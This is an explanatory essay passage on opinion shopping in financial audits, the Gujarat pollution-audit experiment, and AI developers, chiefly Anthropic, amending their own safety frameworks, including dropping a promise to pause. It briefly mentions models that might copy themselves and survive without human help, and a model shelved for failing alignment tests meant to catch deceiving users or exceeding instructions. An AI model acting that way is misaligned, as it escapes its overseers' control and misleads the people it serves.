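A company's managers prepare its accounts. Auditors from an independent accounting firm test a sample of the transactions, confirm balances with banks and customers, and judge the managers' estimates, such as how many debts will go unpaid. The company pays for the audit. In listed American companies, the audit committee, made up of directors who supervise the accounts for the shareholders, now formally chooses the auditor. In the period most of the research covers, managers often had more influence over the choice.

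A clean or "unqualified" opinion means the auditor considers the accounts a fair picture of the company. An auditor who gives a qualified opinion accepts the accounts except for one part, because the company accounted for it wrongly or there was too little evidence to check it. An auditor who thinks the accounts as a whole do not give a fair picture issues an adverse opinion.

A going-concern opinion is an auditor's warning that a company may soon be unable to stay in business. The opinion is usually otherwise clean, since a company close to collapse can still keep accurate accounts. The auditor does not accuse the company of breaking a rule, so the warning is not quite an adverse finding in the sense used so far, but managers have similar reasons to avoid it. Bad opinions are associated with falling share prices and make it harder to raise money, and managers may lose their bonuses or jobs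 because of them.

*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) covers 19,273 American audit opinions from 1996 to 1998. About 6% contained a going-concern warning, and only 11 were qualified. Recent American research on "bad opinions" is therefore mostly about companies in financial trouble rather than disputed bookkeeping.

### Do companies switch after a bad opinion?

Chow and Rice (1982) found that, in a random sample of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion. But those that switched did not systematically move to audit firms that had issued fewer qualified opinions. Limited evidence suggested that they were also no more likely to get a clean opinion afterwards. *A note on audit qualifications and switches* (1992) found much the same in a small sample of Hong Kong companies between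 1981 and 1988.

The Malaysian study *Incidence of Qualified Opinions* (1993) found no link between qualified opinions and switching auditors. Many of the qualifications were fairly minor, so the companies may have had little reason to switch.

More switching after a bad opinion does not prove that companies are looking for a softer auditor, because companies in financial trouble get more bad opinions and may also change auditors for other reasons, such as saving on fees. American studies in this period generally concluded that opinion shopping was futile, because switching did not seem to produce better opinions.

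### Estimating the opinion a company avoided

In 2000 Clive Lennox argued, using British data, that these studies had made the wrong comparison. They compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first, which covered a different year. Suppose 100 companies with clean opinions run into trouble and change auditors. The old auditors would have given 50 of them a bad opinion this year, but the new ones give 30. Bad opinions have still risen from 0 to 30, so switching looks useless, even though it spared 20 companies a bad opinion.

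Nobody can observe the opinion that a dismissed auditor would have given. Lennox estimates it from similar companies that made the opposite choice. His 2002 study applies the method to 828 American dismissals and 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor. It starts with a model of who gets a bad opinion:

Pr(bad opinion) = Φ[γ₀ + γ₁M + γ₂X + D(γ₃ + γ₄M + γ₅X)]

M is 1 if the company's previous audit opinion was bad and 0 otherwise. X stands for measures such as profit, debt and size. D is 1 if the company has changed auditor, so the terms multiplied by D capture any difference between how new and retained auditors report. The expression in square brackets is a score, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns it into a probability.

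New auditors were slightly harsher on companies whose last opinion was clean and much more lenient on those whose last opinion was bad. Changing auditor adds 0.17 to the first group's score and subtracts 0.68 from the second group's, where a higher score means a higher risk of a bad opinion. For example, a company that had a bad opinion last year and scores 0.25 if it keeps its auditor has a 60% risk of another bad opinion. With a new auditor, its score would fall to −0.43 and its risk to 33%. For a company with a clean opinion and a 7% risk, changing auditor would raise the risk to about 10%.

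Lennox then calculated both probabilities for every company and found that the gap between them predicted dismissals far more strongly than chance would explain. He attributes 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17%, to opinion shopping. In those cases, changing auditors cut the estimated risk of a bad opinion by 18 percentage points on average. In the other 686 it raised the risk by almost 2 points, which is why the average over all dismissals shows so little benefit. The companies that shopped for opinions also dismissed their auditors later, on average 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the rest. They may have waited until they could guess what the old auditor would write.

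The 17% is an estimate of motive based on outcomes, so I would not treat it as a count of companies that shopped for a better report. A company that changed auditor only to save money still counts as a shopper if the model gives it a lower risk of a bad report with the new one. Lennox partly checked for this by leaving out the 163 companies that gave a public reason for dismissing their auditors, most often lower fees, and the result barely changed. A harder problem is that managers know things the model leaves out. For instance, a company that has just found a new lender might be both readier to change auditor and less likely to fail.

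In the rule a × L > B + R, a is 0.45 for the company whose risk falls from 60% to 33%, since switching auditors removes a little under half of this year's expected loss. That is modest compared with Tesla's protection against future lawsuits in Texas. But B is also small, because the company only has to find and brief a new auditor, and it keeps its listing and its access to investors.

### Later evidence on opinion shopping

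*Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) applied Lennox's method to many years of Spanish data and also found that companies get more favourable audit opinions by changing audit firms. It found no sign that they did so by changing the partner in charge within the same firm, although Chen and colleagues (2016) had found this in China.

The largest estimates come from Jong-Hag Choi and three co-authors, who studied some 3,560 distressed American companies over nine years. According to the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), they classed 57% of the companies as opinion shoppers. Of the shoppers, 16% received a going-concern opinion, compared with 28% of the others. Among 142 companies that went bankrupt, 45% of the shoppers had received a clean opinion beforehand, compared with 19% of the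 others.

Those figures may include companies that kept their auditors out of habit, because Choi's team counted a company as a shopper if it chose the option, staying or switching, that their model linked to a lower risk of a going-concern opinion. If new auditors are harsher on companies with clean records, as in Lennox's data, many of the "shoppers" were companies with a clean opinion that kept their auditor, and such companies would have received fewer warnings anyway.

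Among companies that shopped for a favourable audit opinion, only those that switched auditors later had to correct their accounts more often than companies that didn't shop. Choi's team suggest that a new auditor has more to lose from an early dismissal because it has yet to recover the cost of learning the client's business. The companies that switched tended to go to smaller audit firms, whose other clients also had poorer audits.

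### Threats that leave no record

An auditor may soften an opinion to avoid losing the client, and researchers who count only dismissals will miss these cases. Suppose an audit firm makes $500,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for six more years, for a total of $3 million. A frank opinion would raise the chance of dismissal by 20 percentage points, which would cost the firm $600,000 on average. A soft opinion carries a 2% chance of a lawsuit or penalty costing $20 million, or $400,000 on average, so the firm does better with the soft opinion. If that chance were 4%, the soft opinion would cost $800,000 on average, and the firm would do better with the frank one.

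Like treaty archives, counts of dismissals miss the threats that succeed. If every auditor gave in to the threat of dismissal, no company would receive a bad opinion, so none would dismiss its auditor after one.

A large audit firm has a reason to resist pressure from a client, because a scandal over one client can drive away the others. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron came to light. But the risk to its reputation had not stopped it from approving Enron's accounts for years.

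An audit committee can also protect the auditor from the managers. Carcello and Neal (2003), in *Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports*, studied going-concern warnings that the six largest audit firms issued to American companies between 1988 and 1999. Auditors were less likely to be dismissed when the committee's members were more independent of management, knew more about corporate governance and owned less of the company's stock. In 2000, they had found that auditors of distressed companies issued going-concern opinions more often when the committee was independent. They conclude that managers can often press the auditor for a clean opinion, and dismiss it if it refuses, when directors with ties to the company dominate the committee.

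Lennox found that audit committees were less likely to approve dismissals that he attributes to opinion shopping. They approved 37 of those 98 dismissals (38%), compared with 379 of 586 others (65%). Companies report the committee's view only when they change auditor, so his data exclude dismissals that committees prevented. Carcello and Neal found that independent committee members left at a higher rate after an auditor's dismissal, and Lennox found this particularly where the committee had disapproved of opinion shopping. These members may have resigned in protest or been removed.

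A later American study, *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality*, contradicts part of this. It found no link between committee members' accounting expertise and auditor dismissals after going-concern opinions, and no committee characteristic that predicted whether a company received such an opinion. The difference may arise because the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent, which leaves researchers much less variation in independence to study.

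### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers can seldom tell whether an audit opinion was true. Pollution audits are easier to check, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney or drain a few days later. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used these repeat measurements to test what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its auditor.

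The Indian state of Gujarat has required environmental audits of its most polluting factories since 1996. Each factory hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year, took samples of air and waste water, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Factories told researchers they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore presumably not taking all the samples.

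The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system, and the rest continued to hire their own auditors. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
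- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported airborne particles within the legal limit at 93% of factories, including 73% at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found 59% of factories over the limit and only 19% at between 75% and 100% of it. The auditors were apparently inventing figures that would pass without attracting attention.

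The results for all pollutants together, calculated from the study's estimates, show how far the new system closed the gap:

| System | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | According to repeat checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory hires auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system. Some audit firms, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second, worked under both systems at once. They also reported compliance less often at factories under the new system, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones does not fully explain the improvement.

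About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and so was the increase in the share of readings within the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour where Gujarat's regulator was likely to act on them, so nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator rarely closed or cut off a factory slightly over the limit, but it threatened or took such steps in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

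The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports, because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory and costs of $1,300, but say these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### What the experiment cannot separate

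Every factory under the new system got all the changes, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment therefore cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat checks had the largest effect. The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which gives a clue to its effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus started. But the researchers did not randomise that timing, and something else could have changed at the start of the year.

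Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay, checks and random assignment depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but faces no checks can pocket the extra money. Checks alone are weak if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency brings in business. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the sampling.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they checked. An audit of a bank's loans, or of an AI developer's safety testing, would be much harder to repeat within a couple of weeks, and a second auditor could honestly disagree with the first. Financial auditors also need time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

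### Rules that make switching costlier

A listed American company that changes auditor must promptly say so in a public filing and disclose any disagreements with the old auditor and any bad opinions from the previous two years. A 1982 study by Smith and Nichols, cited by Lennox, found that share prices fell when the filing revealed a disagreement. *The determinants of the market reaction to an announcement of a change in auditor*, which covers companies on the two main New York exchanges from 1980 to 1986, likewise found that the reaction depended partly on whether the company had received an earlier qualified opinion or disclosed a disagreement.

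Lennox found shopping in America under these rules. He also found it in Britain, where companies did not then have to notify the London Stock Exchange when they changed auditors. There might have been more shopping in America without disclosure, but the rules have gaps. Only a fifth of the companies in his sample gave a reason for the dismissal. A company that dismisses its auditor before the auditor has written a bad opinion has none to disclose, and the typical shopper dismissed its auditor weeks before the year ended. British law now requires the departing auditor of a listed company to state its own reasons for leaving, which are harder for managers to control.

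Stricter supervision of auditors seems to have helped only briefly. Sarbanes–Oxley created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and it began work in 2003. According to the American Accounting Association, Choi's team found that opinion shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006 and then returned to its earlier level.

Compulsory rotation limits how long a company may keep the same auditor. Since 2016, the European Union has set a limit of ten years for listed companies, which member states can extend if the company invites competing bids. The United States requires only the partner in charge of the audit to rotate, every five years. When Congress was preparing the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, three former heads of the SEC supported rotating the whole firm, but Congress did not require it.

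In theory, rotation weakens the threat of dismissal, because an auditor in its final year has no future fees from that client to lose. But if companies choose the replacement, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win other clients. Gujarat already barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and 29% of readings under that system were still false reports of compliance. Rotation also means that more companies have a new auditor at any given time, which is a problem if new auditors are easier to pressure, as Choi's team believe. But their evidence comes from companies that chose to switch, and companies forced to switch might behave differently.

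Under a South Korean law that took effect in 2018, many listed companies choose their own auditor for six years, and then the regulator assigns one for the next three. This stops the company from picking a lenient successor, as random assignment did in Gujarat, but the company still pays the auditor's fee.

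## AI companies' changes to their own safety commitments

The companies that develop the most capable AI models wrote their own safety rules and mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept them. This gives them more freedom than a listed company, which can replace its auditor but cannot rewrite the accounting rules. An AI company that finds one of its rules too burdensome can amend it without having to withdraw from anything. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to stop training new models if its safety measures fell behind.

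### What a safety framework promises

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Most of the rules are conditional. For example, if a model could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must reliably block requests for that help. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because a thief could copy and run them. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

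A company's safety framework lacks most of the features that make a treaty hard to leave. No other party signs it, so the company can change it without anyone's consent. There is no notice period, since Anthropic's rules let the company publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A change also ends the company's old promises, whereas a state that leaves a treaty is still bound by the obligations it incurred before leaving. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish frameworks, which makes it harder for developers to abandon one altogether, but they can still amend it.

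### The promise of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each requiring stricter safeguards than the last. The levels were loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to put the required safeguards in place.

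The policy also committed Anthropic to testing a model at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. The tests were meant to give a warning while effective compute could still increase sixfold before a model became dangerous. Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

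The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote ruled out using rivals' equally dangerous models to justify loosening the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the policy.

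But from the start, Anthropic's board of directors could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to hold the company to its public mission. In October 2024, the company widened the exception so that it could lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the American government to regulate. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

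### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops the general promise to pause. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second group now contains the stricter safeguards for future models, including security strong enough to stop most government-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights. The company writes of these safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

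Three narrower promises about competitors replaced it:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety measures, and delay until it does.
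- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that costs no more to copy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard, which in version 3.0 meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

The company also took on new duties. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report, which covers some models used only internally and explains why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. If that explanation depends heavily on rivals being dangerous too, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Outside experts must review it in certain cases. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method of breaking its own safeguards that works at least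 as well as paying hundreds of outsiders to try to break them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that, by the company's own assessment, it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was one of eight revisions in under three years. The changelog in version 3.4 (2026) describes most of them, and the table lists the six that are easiest to classify as strengthening or weakening the policy.

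| Version | Date | Less demanding | More demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of three; wider exception for rivals' conduct | New threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No duty to define the next safety level in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | None |
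| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Risk Reports, Roadmap, some outside review |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | None | Trust can request outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Company must disclose that it has made redactions |

The other two, versions 3.1 and 3.3, mainly redefined thresholds. Version 3.1 also added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises about competitors do not cover. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current.

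Changing a definition can matter as much as deleting a promise, because the definition determines when the remaining duties apply. In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that AI tools would not cross the threshold for automated research if they made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other obstacles kept overall progress from speeding up. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a sensible aim. But crossing that threshold also makes a model count as "highly capable" and triggers the promises about competitors.

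Earlier changes had also drawn complaints. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, written when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, argued that Anthropic might have abandoned its promise to define level 4 before reaching level 3. The company had deleted the promise seven weeks earlier.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for version 3.0. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had not acted as it had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to implement the highest safeguards. The research organisation RAND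 had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's underlying argument was that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen". It also said it could have kept the old structure and defined levels 4 and 5 so loosely that compliance would be easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

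Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defended it more fully and bluntly. He had helped the testing organisation METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he says he began pushing for the change in February 2025. He thinks a policy works best when it sets an ambitious but achievable goal. The level 3 rules did this, and he credits them with making Claude much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That work needed many busy teams to cooperate, and he thinks they did so because everyone knew the company had publicly declared the goal.

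Karnofsky argues that the rules for the next levels had the opposite effect. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to meet the security requirements by then without something like a pause, potentially for years. Staff knew that declaring a model over a threshold could be extremely damaging to the company, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

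He also rejects the idea that a pause would alert the world to the danger. He expects that, as long as the evidence of danger is ambiguous, a company that paused alone would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He does not rule out a pause in some future circumstances, but he has very low confidence that anyone could specify them in advance.

### The critics' case

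Many critics accept that Anthropic should not have paused merely because an old document required it, but they object that the company made the promise, benefited from it and then withdrew it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" but still wants the company held to account. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

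The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected much of the argument in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), including an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the conditions as they stood, not promising that they would never change.

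Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic had used the promises to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed in part, saying that the first version of the commitments and many staff statements had made them look much firmer than they were, and that this deserved criticism. He disputed the point about regulation because he thought the company had hoped lawmakers would copy its rules.

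The complaint that people relied on these safety commitments resembles one that investors might make when a government leaves a treaty. Sunset clauses protect those investors by keeping the treaty's terms in force for existing investments for a set period. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the commitments, or a legislator who decided because of them that a law could wait, had no such protection.

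Another objection is that Anthropic reversed its exception for competitors. The October 2024 version let the company lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold first. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can now be the first to cross. Williams and Freund describe the reversal more neutrally. They say the company used to start with strict safeguards and relax them if others were lax, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and adds to them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. A developer that cannot tell how far ahead it is would have had to stop under the old rule but may continue under the new one.

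Williams and Freund first disliked the change but later saw it more favourably. They compare three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and publish more. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and that Anthropic is still largely "grading its own homework".

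Karnofsky and his critics disagree most about what made the old policy effective. Karnofsky thinks a public goal and the embarrassment of missing it are enough. Mowshowitz thinks people's anger at a broken commitment enforced the old policy, and that nobody can be as angry about a missed aspiration. The level 3 safeguards do not settle this, since Anthropic built them while it had both a public goal and a promise to stop.

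### Was there an adverse finding?

No outside body had ruled that Anthropic broke its policy, and none had the power to. Nor had the company declared that any of its models required level 4 safeguards. Anthropic therefore changed its policy when a burdensome duty was still only a prospect. In this respect, the change is closer to Rwanda's exit from the African Court while an embarrassing case was pending than to Tesla's departure from Delaware after a defeat.

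A safety framework has no independent judge, so the company would suffer the expected loss (L) in the rule a × L > B + R only if its own staff concluded that a model was dangerous enough. The company could avoid the loss by deciding that the model was not, and a government before a court has no such option. Karnofsky's account of the pressure on those judgements suggests a real risk that the penalty would distort them. That risk is the best argument for removing the penalty, but it is also an argument for having somebody else make the judgement.

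Amending a framework can also cost a company less than abandoning it. Suppose a company sees a 40% chance of a pause that would cost it $20 billion, so its expected loss (L) is $8 billion. Abandoning the whole framework would avoid that loss but cost $3 billion in staff and customers who value the framework (B) and $6 billion in damaged reputation (R). The company would keep the framework, because the $9 billion cost of leaving exceeds the $8 billion saved. If it can delete only the clause on pausing, it avoids the same $8 billion loss, keeps the benefits and perhaps suffers $2 billion in damage to its reputation, so it amends. A researcher who counts only departures would record the company as having stayed.

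When Trinidad and Tobago tried to narrow its treaty obligations with a reservation, a UN committee could rule the reservation invalid, whereas only Anthropic's own internal bodies could have stopped the company from amending its safety commitments.

### Clauses on competitors

Other developers adopted clauses about their rivals after Anthropic widened its own exception in October 2024. Google DeepMind added one to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

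OpenAI followed in April 2025 with the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to publicly acknowledge the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

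Meta reached a similar result through the wording of its February 2025 framework, in which it said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophes. If a rival's model already makes the same catastrophe possible, Meta's model arguably does not enable it uniquely. Anthropic had rejected this reasoning in a 2023 footnote.

The clauses differ in how far they let a company relax its commitments. OpenAI's takes effect only after a rival has acted, so the first company to build a dangerous model remains bound. Google DeepMind's wording has no such trigger. OpenAI's clause also requires it to stay safer than the rival, but this is a low minimum if the rival is careless. If three companies rate 9, 8 and 3 out of 10 for safety, a rule that each must stay just above the weakest lets the first two fall to 4.

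States also sometimes suspend a treaty obligation because another member has broken the treaty, but a court may later decide whether the breach occurred. AI companies judge their rivals' safeguards for themselves, with little information. Karnofsky cites this difficulty as a reason to keep Anthropic's own promises about competitors modest.

### Measuring whether companies keep their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and co-authors examined eight earlier commitments that sixteen companies had made to the Biden administration, beginning in July 2023. These included testing models before release and protecting model weights. The researchers wrote a scoring rubric for each commitment and applied it to the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting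 model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

The study counts only public evidence, so a company that protects its model weights well but says nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed. Some secrecy about security is reasonable. The low scores are therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot check the companies' promises than that the companies have broken them.

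*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score 52%. Nearly all the frameworks failed to state a level of AI capability at which the company would pause development, so in 2026 Anthropic gave up a kind of promise that most of its competitors had never clearly made. The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents.

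The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, publishes a regular AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by Google DeepMind with a C, and the other five got a D or lower. The July 2026 edition reported that companies had weakened their pledges to pause. The institute wants such pledges to be strict and chooses what the index measures, so the grades partly reflect its priorities. The changes in wording are easier to verify because anyone can compare the old and new documents.

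None of these studies tests whether companies weaken a promise just before keeping it becomes burdensome. Testing this would require a record of every revision at all twelve companies and an estimate of how close each company was to the relevant threshold.

### Delays that companies accepted

Companies have also held back models despite commercial reasons to release them. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in internal alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI could instead have lowered its standards to keep to the release date.

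But the sacrifice was limited. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons for caution.

Anthropic announced a delay to its next AI models on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still calls a general halt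 to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies need to slow down and that legislation should require it.

This supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can pause without having bound itself to do so. It is weaker evidence about the promise Anthropic removed, which might have required it to stop for years while its rivals continued. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost much. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. According to Nolan, the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

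## What predicts leaving

No one had ruled against Anthropic when it dropped its promise to pause, and Argentina stayed in ICSID despite losing 26 investment cases. Losing is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for leaving. The explanation has to include what the party stood to lose, the disadvantages of leaving, and who could prevent it.

| Party and mechanism | What was at stake | When it moved to leave | How it could leave | Check on the decision | What leaving removed | Did it return? |
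|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, consular protocol | Final death sentences | After three cases | Letter | None effective | New cases | No |
| Zimbabwe, SADC tribunal | Land seizures | Nine months after losing | Not lawfully while in SADC | Other governments | Nearly all future cases | Tribunal stayed shut |
| Rwanda, African Court | A platform for opponents | While cases were pending | Letter, one year's notice | None effective | New cases after a year | No |
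| Tanzania, African Court | Criminal convictions | After many losses | Letter, one year's notice | None effective | New cases after a year | No |
| Benin and Côte d'Ivoire, African Court | Political rivals; in Benin also a property dispute | 25 and 6 days after an order | Letter, one year's notice | None effective | New cases after a year | No |
| Burundi and the Philippines, ICC | Leaders' liberty | During examinations | Letter, one year's notice | Parliament or courts, in theory | Mainly later crimes | No |
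| South Africa, ICC | Visits by wanted leaders | After losing in its own courts | Letter, one year's notice | Courts and parliament | Later duties to arrest | Revoked its notice |
| Hungary, ICC | Visits by an ally | Before the ICC found it at fault | Letter, one year's notice | Parliament, which agreed | Later duties to arrest | Reversed its decision |
| Bolivia and Ecuador, ICSID | Control of natural resources | Before their largest losses | Letter, six months' notice | None effective | Little | Ecuador did, in 2021 |
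| Venezuela, ICSID | Nationalised oil projects | Weeks after losing elsewhere | Letter, six months' notice | None effective | Little | No |
| Honduras, ICSID | A claim first put at $10.8 billion | During the case | Letter, six months' notice | None effective | Little | Yes, in 2026 |
| Argentina, ICSID | Cost of the 2002 crisis | Never | Letter, six months' notice | Not tested | Almost nothing | Never left |
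| Britain, European Court of Human Rights | Prisoner voting, deportations | Not so far | Letter, six months' notice | Parliament and coalition partners | Part, since other treaties remain | Never left |
| Tesla, Delaware courts | Chief executive's pay | Two days after losing | Shareholder vote | Shareholders, who agreed | Most future lawsuits | No |
| X, EU disinformation code | Public criticism | 106 days after criticism | Announcement | None effective | No legal duties | No |
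| Indofood, palm oil roundtable | Labour practices | 76 days after losing | Letter | None effective | The panel's supervision | No |
| Companies shopping for audit opinions | Share price and loans | Before the next opinion | New auditor | Audit committee | Part of the risk | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, its own safety policy | A long pause in training | Before any finding | New version | Its own board | The general duty to pause | Promise not restored |

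### Five candidate predictors

In many of these cases, the people who decided to leave stood to lose something personally. Duterte faced prison, Musk faced losing his pay, and the governments of Rwanda and Côte d'Ivoire faced rivals who were using the court against them. For such leaders, L in the rule a × L > B + R may be their own expected loss instead of their country's or company's.

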